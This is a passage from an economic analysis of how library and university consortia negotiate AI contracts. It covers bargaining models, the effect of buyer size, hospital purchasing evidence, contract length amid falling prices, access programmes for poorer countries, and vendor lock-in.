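- R is the seller's net income without the deal, for example from students who would buy their own subscriptions.
- s is the seller's share of the gain, between 0 and 1.

At a price p, the buyer gets V − p and the seller gets p − c. Without a deal they get A and R. Their joint gain from agreeing is therefore (V − p) + (p − c) − A − R, which simplifies to V − c − A − R. The price drops out because it only moves money from one side to the other. The seller ends up with R plus its share of the gain:

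p − c = R + s(V − c − A − R)

Adding c to both sides gives the price:

**p = c + R + s(V − c − A − R)**

The table applies this to two imaginary contracts. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real one.

| | Journals | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer (V) | $100 | $100 |
| Cost of service (c) | $10 | $10 |
| Buyer's outside option (A) | $20 | $60 |
| Seller's income without the deal (R) | $0 | $15 |
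| Joint gain | $70 | $15 |
| Seller's share (s) | ½ | ½ |
| Price (p) | $45 | $32.50 |

The journal buyer's $20 is the value of free copies and loans. The AI buyer's $60 could come from a rival model worth $95 to the university that costs $35. With an equal split, each extra $10 in A, the value of the buyer's alternative, lowers the price by $5, and each extra $10 in R, the value of the seller's alternative, raises it by $5. The AI buyer pays less because its alternative is much better, even though the seller also has an alternative that pushes the price up.

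The AI deal also matters less to both sides. The university is only $7.50 better off than it would be with the rival model, while the journal buyer is $35 better off than it would be without the bundle. Because the AI deal leaves so little gain to share, an expensive contract term can easily prevent it. If audits and notice periods cost the company $20 and were worth only $3 to the university, the two would have no reason to sign.

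Under this model, an AI company might also start with a very low price and raise it later. A company that expects some users to become paying customers can count their future business against its costs. If it valued that business at $20, the price would fall by $10, to $22.50. By renewal, it may already have won those customers, and the university may have built its courses around the product. If leaving would now cost the university $30, A falls from $60 to $30 and the price rises to $47.50, which is more than the journal buyer pays. Keeping its alternatives therefore matters as much to a consortium as the first year's price.

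### Why a bigger group may not pay less

Suppose ten identical universities negotiate the journal contract together. Its value, its cost and the alternatives are all ten times as large, so the formula gives a total of $450, or $45 each. Both the publisher and the universities would lose ten times as much if the talks failed. A larger group pays less per member only if its size changes one of the formula's inputs out of proportion to the number of members.

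Chipty and Snyder (1999) found in *The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining* that merging improves buyers' bargaining position if each additional customer adds less to the seller's surplus than the one before, and worsens it if each adds more. A university on its own negotiates over the cost of serving one more customer, because the seller expects its other customers to sign anyway, whereas a group negotiates over the average cost of serving all its members.

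In the table, two universities each value a service at $100, and neither they nor the seller has an alternative. Buyer and seller split the gain equally.

| How costs change | Cost of serving the first | Cost of adding the second | Price each, buying separately | Price each, buying together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | $10 | $40 | $70.00 | $62.50 |
| Constant | $25 | $25 | $62.50 | $62.50 |
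| Falling | $40 | $10 | $55.00 | $62.50 |

In the first row, adding one university when the other is already a customer costs the seller $40. That leaves a gain of $60, which the seller and the university split equally, so the university pays $70. If the universities negotiate together, they get $200 of value from a service that costs the seller $50. Splitting the $150 gain equally brings the total price to $125, or $62.50 each. If each additional customer costs the seller less than the last, the universities do better by negotiating separately.

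Evidence on whether larger buyers negotiate lower prices is mixed. Chipty and Snyder studied American cable television and estimated that each additional viewer added more to a channel's surplus than the last, so cable operators weakened their bargaining position by merging. They concluded that the operators merged to become more efficient. But Doudchenko and Yurukoglu (2016), in *Size Effects and Bargaining Power in the Multichannel Television Industry*, estimated that large distributors such as Comcast negotiated fees about 25% lower than small ones did. Normann, Ruffle and Snyder (2021), in *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?*, found more support for the theory that the effect of size depends on how surplus changes with volume. In their laboratory experiment, a seller bargained with buyers of different sizes, and larger buyers got discounts only when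 the seller's cost of supplying one more unit was rising.

In a theoretical model, Inderst and Montez (2019), in *Buyer power and mutual dependency in a model of negotiations*, found that a larger buyer pays more per unit if buyers have little bargaining power to begin with, because size makes each side more dependent on the other. A university system with half a million users is a valuable customer, but it would struggle to move all of them to another supplier quickly.

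A large group can also have better alternatives. *How Strong Buyers Spur Upstream Innovation* (Inderst and Wey, 2005) models large buyers whose terms depend entirely on the value of their alternative supply. The imaginary university cooperative described earlier would spend $3.8 million a year on staff, security, support and insurance, or $9.50 for each of its 400,000 people. A single university of 10,000 that managed with a third of that budget would pay about $127 per person. Only a large group can plausibly threaten to run its own service. However, a small college can rent an open-weight model from a commercial host by the token, which gives it much of the same bargaining power without a consortium.

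### When computing is scarce

AI companies need expensive chips to answer questions, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's publications, described demand for those chips in November 2026 as still ahead of supply. In theory, this shortage should help large buyers. *Buyer Power and Supplier Incentives* (Inderst and Wey, 2007) showed that they can get better terms from a supplier with limited capacity or rising costs, partly because they are harder to replace. A supplier that loses a small customer can sell the spare capacity to the next buyer at almost the same price, but one that loses a huge customer has much more capacity to sell and may need to offer discounts.

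Library consortia are too small for the threat of leaving to help them much. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The $13 million that California State University pays OpenAI in a year would cover about three hours of that spending. Even the US government's expected payments to Anthropic equal about 1.5% of what the company spends on computing. If a consortium left, a company of that size could resell the capacity almost at once.

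Oxera, an economics consultancy, warns that a large order can also raise the price if it pushes a supplier to its capacity limit. This doesn't contradict Inderst and Wey, because pooling existing purchases differs from adding new ones. A library consortium adds demand if it gives AI to people who have never used it.

A shortage of computing changes both sides' alternatives. If the AI company could earn $25 by selling the same computing to a business, R would rise from $15 to $25 and the price from $32.50 to $37.50. The shortage would probably also make rival models and rented servers more expensive. If that lowered A to $50, the price would rise further to $42.50, almost as high as in the journal example. A company might also keep its price but tighten message limits, so a consortium needs a guaranteed allowance as well as a fixed price.

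Consortia could get lower prices by being flexible about when they use the service. A library that wants to transcribe 50,000 old letters can wait until night, when the company probably has idle machines. If serving the library at that hour cost $5 and the company had no other use for the capacity, the price would fall to $22.50. Patrons asking questions at the reference desk can't wait, so this would suit only part of a library's work.

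The shortage may ease. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year. A consortium that fixes today's price for three years could therefore still be paying shortage prices after the shortage has ended.

### What hospitals learned from buying together

American hospitals have long bought supplies through group purchasing organisations, which negotiate contracts that members can use. In 2002 the General Accounting Office compared prices at 18 hospitals in one metropolitan area and found that group prices for pacemakers ranged from 26% below to 39% above what hospitals paid when they negotiated alone (Scanlon, 2002, *Group Purchasing Organizations*).

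Small hospitals gained most reliably from group contracts. For pacemakers, the four hospitals with fewer than 200 beds always did better with a group contract, though usually by only 1 to 6%. The three with more than 500 beds did better on just one of 11 models. The largest groups did better than smaller ones on 18 of 19 types of safety needle but on only five of 18 pacemakers. This was a pilot study that left out manufacturers' rebates, so its percentages are a poor guide to hospitals today. The pattern is still plausible for universities, since small colleges usually lack the lawyers and negotiators that large universities often have.

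Later research found modest savings. In *The value of group purchasing*, Lin and Wang (2025) estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in a purchasing group's scale lowered an average hospital's supply costs by 2.7%, or about $720,000 a year. Their study of a merger between two of the largest groups found similar results. But *Paradox of GPO size and a hospital's relative power for purchasing efficiency* (2024) points to concerns that a few large groups dominate the market and that hospitals have lost buying power relative to them.

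Craig, Grennan and Swanson (2020), in *Mergers and Marginal Costs*, found that hospitals saved 1.9% on important supplies after another system bought them, while the buyers saved nothing. Hospitals often pay very different prices for the same product, but the mergers produced only about 7% of the savings predicted by assuming that merging hospitals would adopt the better of their two contracts. A university consortium should therefore expect to save much less than it would if every member paid the lowest member's price.

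Pooled buying of medicines has had larger effects. Most of the price studies in *A systematic review of pooled procurement of medicines and vaccines* found that prices fell, and one found an average fall of 15%. The effect was smaller where there were fewer suppliers. Only a few companies sell frontier models, so pooling alone would probably save a library consortium less than 15%.

Hospitals seem to gain more from promising to use one supplier. According to Scanlon, a hospital that bought only a quarter of its cardiac stents from one manufacturer might pay nearly three times as much per stent as one that bought all its stents from that manufacturer. Research that Craig and colleagues review found that health insurers' ability to steer patients to particular hospitals affected prices more than the insurers' size did. In their own study, however, hospitals that concentrated their purchases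 on fewer suppliers did not save more after merging.

A university with a model gateway can steer its users in much the same way. It could offer to make one company's model the default for a year in return for a lower price, while keeping the others available. The company would gain a lot of business if most people never changed the default, and the university could still leave. This seems safer than an exclusive contract, which would weaken the university's alternatives before the next renewal.

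Hospitals also provide better evidence on price secrecy than libraries do. Grennan and Swanson (2019), in *Transparency and Negotiated Prices*, found that hospitals negotiated lower prices after gaining access to information about what their peers bought and paid. The savings went mainly to hospitals that had been paying relatively high prices for products they bought in large volumes. This supports the demand for open contracts. But hospitals' prices were slow to change, which limited the savings, and a consortium locked into a three-year AI price would have the same problem.

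Library consortia should not copy the way hospital purchasing groups are funded. Manufacturers pay these groups a fee, typically a percentage of each hospital's purchases, so a group can earn more when prices are higher. The groups answer that hospitals join voluntarily and would leave if the prices were bad. Still, a library consortium can avoid this conflict of interest by charging its members a flat fee.

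### How long should a contract last?

A long journal contract with a cap on price increases can protect a library because journal prices normally rise, but the price of AI work of a given quality has been falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell by 66% a quarter just after models first reached a score, and by 32% a quarter two years later.

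*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of a five- to tenfold fall in price each year. Any such figure probably overstates what a university would save. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks but can be brittle in practice. Some of the fall may also come from companies selling at a loss to win customers, which they can't do forever.

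A fixed price quickly becomes a bad deal. Suppose a consortium needs the same amount and quality of work for three years, and the work initially costs $100,000 a quarter. Each negotiation costs $50,000 in staff time and resets the price to the market rate.

| How often the price resets | Payments to the supplier, if prices fall 47% a quarter | Cost of negotiating | Total | Total if prices fall 32% a quarter |
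|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | $213,000 | $600,000 | $813,000 | $909,000 |
| Every six months | $278,000 | $300,000 | $578,000 | $668,000 |
| Every year | $434,000 | $150,000 | $584,000 | $654,000 |
| Never | $1,200,000 | $50,000 | $1,250,000 | $1,250,000 |

Resetting the price every six or twelve months costs about half as much as fixing it for three years. If prices stayed level, the three-year contract would be the cheapest of the four options. A larger consortium should negotiate more often, because each price cut saves it more money and the staff time costs about the same.

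But few universities would want the same quality of AI for three years, and the best models have not become cheaper in the same way. An earlier version of *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, even as a fixed level of performance became cheaper on at least one of them. A consortium that promises its members a frontier model should therefore expect to pay about the same each year for a better model. If last year's quality is good enough, it should expect the bill to fall steeply. The contract needs to specify whether the consortium is buying a frontier model or a fixed level of quality.

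Martindale (2026), in *The price of AI is crashing*, argues that customers have little reason to be loyal to one vendor or commit to subscriptions when prices fall so fast. But very short contracts have drawbacks. Lecturers need to know a tool will still be available next term, and a consortium that has won good privacy terms doesn't want to renegotiate them every six months.

A price-review clause lets the consortium renegotiate only the price and keep the rest of the contract. Every six months, the consortium could run a private set of test questions on the available models. If any company offered a model that did at least as well as the current one for less, the supplier would have to match the price or let members leave without penalty. The supplier could reasonably object that a rival's price might be a short promotion, so the clause could count only prices that had been generally available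 for three months. The supplier might also ask to raise its price if its costs went up. A consortium could accept that with a cap of, say, 5% a year, since its members could still leave if a rival became cheaper.

California State's right to cancel each year and the US government's percentage discounts provide part of this protection. But much of the saving comes from newer, cheaper models, and an agency gets it only if someone tests those models and moves its work to them.

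### Would AI companies trade access for collections?

AI companies train their models on text, and libraries hold a lot of it, including material that nobody has scanned. A consortium could offer that material in return for cheaper access. Suppose a collection is worth $10 to the AI company in the example above, and the library has no other buyer for it. The offer works like a $10 cut in the company's costs, so the price falls by $5, to $27.50. If a rival company would also pay $10 for the collection, the library's outside option improves by $10 and the price falls by the full $10.

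The library would do just as well in the second case by selling the collection for cash and buying AI separately. Separate contracts would also be easier for the public to judge, because a combined contract could hide a poor price for the AI behind a generous valuation of the collection.

Libraries have little to sell AI companies from their collections of ordinary books. They own the copies but usually not the copyright, so they can't license the text. An AI company can also buy its own copies and scan them, as the judge in Anthropic's copyright case allowed. The settlement in that case was compensation for piracy, so it's a poor guide to what a company would pay a library. Libraries have even less to sell from the e-books and journals they license, because the publisher controls the files.

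Libraries have more to offer when they own something unique, such as the only surviving run of a local newspaper or recordings in a language with few written sources. Even then, they may need permission from donors or the people recorded. They also tend to want such material to be free for everyone, and an AI company has no reason to pay for scans it can download from the library's website.

This bargaining power is also hard to use twice, because once a company has copied a collection, the library can't withhold it at the next renewal. A national library in a country like Estonia may even want AI companies to have its books for free, because models trained on more Estonian text would probably serve its readers better. A company that knows this has little reason to offer a discount in return for the books.

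Scanning may be the most useful thing for a library to ask for. If a company paid $30 a volume to scan 100,000 rare books, the work would be worth $3 million, almost a quarter of California State's annual payment to OpenAI. The library should keep a full set of the scans and the right to give them to anyone, including the company's competitors. It should also keep patrons' conversations with AI out of any such trade because they are not the library's to sell, even though they may be more valuable to a company than old newspapers.

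## Who gains from joint purchasing of AI

Whether joint purchasing spreads the benefits of AI depends on which benefits are meant. A consortium can negotiate a good contract and still leave most people without access to a strong model, and its payments can help the largest AI companies grow.

Access is concentrated when only some people can use the strongest models. Profit is concentrated when a few companies and their shareholders earn most of the money. Control is concentrated when a few companies decide which models exist, what those models refuse to do and who may use them.

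Access to AI, income from it and control over it don't always spread together. If a government bought everyone a ChatGPT subscription, access would be nearly equal, but OpenAI would earn more and still make all the decisions. If universities hosted open-weight models, they would control how those models behave on campus, but people elsewhere might gain nothing.

A consortium affects access most directly, because it can pay for people who would otherwise go without. It can lower the seller's profit per user, though not necessarily its total profit. It has very little effect on control, except that it can get notice before a model changes or choose models that anyone can download.

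### Who pays for AI

The NPR story *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February 2026. The figure comes from Bowley and Wadford's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026), which covers only households that bank with Bank of America. Other payment records give similar results. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes a Harvard Business School working paper that used the card payments of 174 million consumers, 2.9% of whom paid for at least one major AI service in April. PNC Bank's data put the share of households at about 2%, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*.

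Surveys find many more users of paid versions of AI than card records do. In Parks Associates' *AI is moving beyond free*, 22% of consumers in homes with internet access said they used a paid version. Some of them have an employer that pays, which their own card records would not show.

Among Bank of America customers who pay for AI, households with incomes above $125,000 are the largest group, although spending grew fastest in February among those earning $75,000 to $125,000. Many people find the free versions good enough, so the fact that the other 97% of customers don't pay doesn't mean they can't afford to.

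Subscribers mainly get more use of better models. In June, free users of ChatGPT could send its default model 10 messages every five hours, or at most 48 a day, before OpenAI switched them to a weaker one. The $20 plan allowed up to 1,280 a day, far more than most people need. Subscribers can also build custom versions, such as a Spanish tutor that speaks slowly and waits for an answer. OpenAI has tested advertisements on free users and on subscribers to its cheaper Go plan, and promises that advertisers don't influence the answers.

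People with paid versions use AI more for work. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* found that, among employed people who use AI, 38% of free users use it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who pay for it themselves and 76% of those with an employer's subscription. This doesn't show that a subscription makes people more productive, since someone who wants AI for work is more likely to get one.

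The difference between free and paid versions may grow. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, told NPR that the company would probably always offer a free version of ChatGPT, but he did not promise a free version of its successor. He expects the successor to be an assistant that carries out tasks on its own, and it may cost too much to give away. If it does, institutional access will matter more in a few years than it does now.

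### Income, age and country

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February survey of 5,119 American adults, found that 49% used chatbots. The share was 41% among people with lower incomes and 66% among those with upper incomes. Use varied more by age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 23% of those aged 65 or over.

Income also affects which service people use. The table gives the household incomes of each service's weekly users in March and April 2026, from a survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos.

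| Group | Household income under $50,000 | Household income of $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 24% | 50% |
| Claude users | 6% | 80% |
| Microsoft Copilot users | 15% | 64% |
| ChatGPT users | 17% | 60% |
| Gemini users | 20% | 56% |
| Grok users | 22% | 56% |
| Meta AI users | 32% | 37% |

All six services have free versions, so price can't be the whole explanation. Meta puts its assistant into apps that people of every income already have, while Claude probably attracts people who use AI in professional jobs. (Only 201 people in the survey used Claude, so its figures are less certain than ChatGPT's.)

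Most people who don't use chatbots aren't held back by the lack of a subscription. Six in ten told Gottfried and colleagues that lack of interest was a major reason, and about seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Fewer than a third said that not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason. But 20% of adults with lower incomes had never heard of chatbots, compared with 4% of those with upper incomes, and these people haven't decided against using them.

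A library that buys subscriptions will mostly help people who already use AI. Classes would do more for people who don't. People who decide against AI after trying it have made a reasonable choice, though they may be giving something up. *The GenAI Divide* (Waikar, 2026) describes research in which households that used ChatGPT did administrative and educational tasks more efficiently and had more time for leisure. Younger and wealthier households were more likely to use it.

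The differences between countries are larger. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, used AI in early 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) puts the figures for the first half of 2025 at 22.9% and 13.1%. The gap widened from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points, but the ratio between the two rates rose only from about 1.75 to 1.79, because use grew by nearly the same proportion in both regions. Microsoft bases these figures on activity on its own products, adjusted for other devices, so they are rough, especially where most people go online by phone.

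### Does a joint contract make the seller richer?

California State University pays OpenAI $13 million a year for 533,000 students and staff. If the university had bought nothing and 2.9% of them had paid $20 a month for ChatGPT, OpenAI would have earned about $3.7 million. Individual sales would have earned more than the contract only if over 10% had subscribed. Students may well subscribe more often than other Americans, and serving everyone costs OpenAI more than serving a few. Still, the contract probably increased OpenAI's revenue while giving most users a price they could not have got alone.

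Joint purchasing can give more people access to AI without distributing the profits more widely. Consortia spend too little to change who profits from AI. Bank of America's analysts expect that American consumers could eventually spend $75 billion a year on AI, more than 5,000 times what California State pays. To keep more of the money for the public, a consortium would have to own part of the service, as in the university cooperative that Schneider proposes.

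### Journals for poorer countries

A consortium normally helps only its members' users, and poor countries have few institutions that can pay. Two programmes have tried to solve this problem for journals.

EIFL (Electronic Information for Libraries) is a nonprofit that works with library consortia in developing countries and in countries such as Poland and Chile. According to EIFL's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it asks the national consortia what they need, negotiates a multi-year framework agreement with a publisher and fixes the price. Each consortium then decides whether to sign with the publisher. The publisher doesn't have to negotiate separately with dozens of small buyers, and a library in Malawi doesn't need its own negotiator.

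EIFL had agreements for 84 commercial resources from 24 sellers at the end of 2025 and counted partner consortia in 36 countries, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. It also negotiates open-access fees, and authors who published under those agreements in 2025 saved $6.3 million on 2,945 articles, or about $2,150 an article. EIFL estimated that libraries saved about $750 million on subscriptions in 2024, though much of that is presumably the value of extra access.

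Research4Life relies on publishers' generosity. UN agencies, universities and more than 150 publishers run it together, and it serves more than 12,000 institutions in over 120 countries, according to STM's *Research4Life looks beyond access at 25th anniversary gathering*. WIPO's *Eligibility* gives the terms for the part of the programme that covers technology. Institutions in the poorest countries, such as Ethiopia and Nepal, pay nothing, while those in a second group, which includes Nigeria, Egypt and Viet Nam, pay $1,500 a year. UN-recognised refugee camps get free access in any country.

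Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa are on neither list. An older version of the rules from UNEP, the UN's environment agency, excluded any country with a total national income above $1 trillion, however poor its people were. A badly funded college in rural India therefore gets no more help than a rich institute in Mumbai. Publishers have a reason to exclude large countries, since they can sell subscriptions there.

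The programme also leaves out individuals. *How Can Biomedical Journals Help to Tackle Global Poverty?* pointed out in 2006 that a doctor or teacher working alone could not join, and membership is still limited to nonprofit institutions. EIFL similarly requires readers to connect through their institution's network. Someone who can't travel to a library gets little from either programme.

Publishers can also withdraw free access. In 2011 five of them removed more than 2,500 journals from Hinari, Research4Life's health programme, for readers in Bangladesh, according to *Knowledge sharing in global health research*. They restored access after a public outcry. The editors of PLoS Medicine used the episode in *On the Path to Global Open Access* (2011) to contrast free access that carries no legal rights with open access, which a publisher can't take back. *Towards Open and Equitable Access to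 Research and Knowledge for Development* argued that Hinari might be a marketing device that prepared growing countries for paid national licences. AI companies' $1 offers to the US government worked in much the same way.

Sometimes the best material was missing from the start. Villafuerte-Gálvez, Curioso and Gayoso (2007), in *Biomedical Journals and Global Poverty*, tested Hinari from Peru and could not open any of the top five journals from major publishers such as Elsevier and Nature. Even so, the programme seems to have done a lot of good. STM's *25 Years of Advancing Research Equity* cites independent studies in which participating institutions published up to 75% more. STM is the publishers' own association and 75% is the best case, but a smaller increase would still be impressive given how little the programme cost publishers.

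### What an AI version would cost

Giving away access costs an AI company more than it costs a publisher, because every answer uses computing power. Suppose each of Research4Life's 12,000 institutions had 1,000 users who asked 200 short questions a year. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price of 5.6 cents a question, each institution would cost $11,200 a year and the whole programme about $134 million. An open-weight model at 1.7 cents a question would reduce that to $3,400 per institution and $41 million in total, but a $1,500 fee per institution still wouldn't cover it.

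An AI company might therefore donate a weaker model or a small usage allowance, much as publishers withheld their best journals from Peru. An EIFL-style agreement looks more dependable. EIFL notes that publishers can change or withdraw their own discounts for authors at any time, so it gets discounts in writing for several years. For AI, EIFL could negotiate one price with a commercial host of open-weight models and another with a frontier company, and let each national consortium choose a mix.

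Such a programme should judge institutions by their own budgets, so that poor colleges in India and Brazil qualify. It would also have to decide whether to publish its prices. EIFL shows its prices only to its national coordinators, and a seller may well offer Malawi a bigger discount if Canada can't see it. But Research4Life publishes its fee, and richer countries still pay more. A public price list based on income would let poor buyers compare offers without giving everyone a reason to demand the lowest price.

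### Could large contracts shut out rivals?

Schneider argues that AI companies want contracts with universities because universities form habits that last for decades. A student who spends four years with ChatGPT may ask for it at work and later choose it for a whole company. Already, 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, while only about a quarter use Gemini, the next most popular.

The Harvard paper is evidence against customers having strong habits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each kept only 20 to 45% of their paying customers for a year. Customers increasingly treated the services as close substitutes, and they switched more when a company released a major model. PNC found that subscriptions were "getting stickier", but they could still be easy to give up.

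Institutions can't switch AI providers as easily as individuals, who can cancel a subscription in a minute. A university that switches has to retrain staff and rebuild its assistants. Companies are also trying to keep individuals from leaving. Early in 2026, Google began connecting Gemini to Gmail, Photos and YouTube, and an assistant with access to ten years of someone's email is harder to replace. Dependence on the tools and data connected to a model is therefore a bigger concern than habit.

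Large multi-year contracts can also keep new suppliers from getting started. Suppose ten university systems each spend $10 million a year on AI, and a new company needs $25 million in yearly sales to survive. If every system buys from one supplier for three years, and a third of the contracts end each year, about $33 million of business comes up for renewal annually. The newcomer would have to win three-quarters of that in its first year, compared with a quarter of the full $100 million if all the contracts lasted one year.

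The contracts can have this effect without forbidding other suppliers. Once a university has paid for half a million seats, a rival product has to be good enough that people will pay for it as well.

### Buying in a way that helps new suppliers

The same spending could help a rival. California State's $13 million a year would more than cover the $8 million cost of the hypothetical cooperative described earlier. A small company with a three-year order from a consortium could hire staff and borrow money against it. This is the best reply to the worry about entrenchment, because scattered customers can't give a newcomer such an order.

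Joint purchasing of access to open-weight models helps the companies that run them more than it helps their developers, since anyone may download the files without paying. If Amazon and the Chinese developers stopped releasing new models, universities would have only the old ones. Schneider points out that Swiss universities have trained their own model, but a purchasing consortium could not afford to train one at the frontier. It could more realistically pay to adapt an existing model for teaching or for a neglected language, and publish the result.

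| Contract choice | Helps the current supplier | Helps competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Several years with no exit | One year, or a yearly right to leave |
| Payment | Seats for everyone in advance | Payment for actual use |
| Budget | All of it for one company | A share for new suppliers and open-weight models |
| Where people work | The supplier's app | The institution's own chat page |
| Graduates | Continued accounts with the same supplier | Help with moving their work elsewhere |

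The choices in the middle column are often cheaper at first. If a buyer like California State split its budget, it could lose part of its discount, and staff would have to review the privacy and accessibility of every extra product. The right to leave each year and a separate chat page seem the most worthwhile alternatives, because they still let the consortium give most of its business to the best company.

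How a long purchasing commitment affects competition depends on which supplier gets it. Guaranteeing three years of business to a new nonprofit host may create a competitor, while guaranteeing the same to OpenAI mostly removes customers its rivals could have won.

### Models that aren't for sale

A consortium can't buy access to a model that its developer won't sell, however the contract is designed. Some models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, are available only to approved organisations. Companies can also keep a model for their own staff, and outsiders may not know that it exists.

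AI companies are heavy users of their own products. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That rate can't last, since a year of it would multiply their use about 4,000 times. But heavy internal use means that a company's researchers compete with its customers for computing power, and a company that expects AI to speed up its research may prefer to serve the researchers first.

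If keeping a model private for six months helped a company stay ahead of its rivals and earned it an extra $500 million, the company would not give that up for a combined offer of $50 million from every library consortium in the country. In the bargaining formula, the seller's cost includes the $500 million it would lose, so no price would leave both sides better off.

Restricting access to a model is sometimes justified. A model that can break into well-defended computer networks could do serious harm if anyone with a library card could use it. A consortium could still help the people who protect its members' networks apply for restricted models together, with one set of safeguards and one person responsible for them.

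A purchasing consortium can ask for a contract clause that gives its members each new model on the day that other paying customers get it. This would prevent a company from selling businesses a better model than it sells libraries. A supplier paid a fixed price per seat would probably refuse unless the contract also limited how much members could use its most expensive models. The clause would not cover models that the company used only internally. A government could require companies to disclose those models or restrict how they use them, but a consortium could not.
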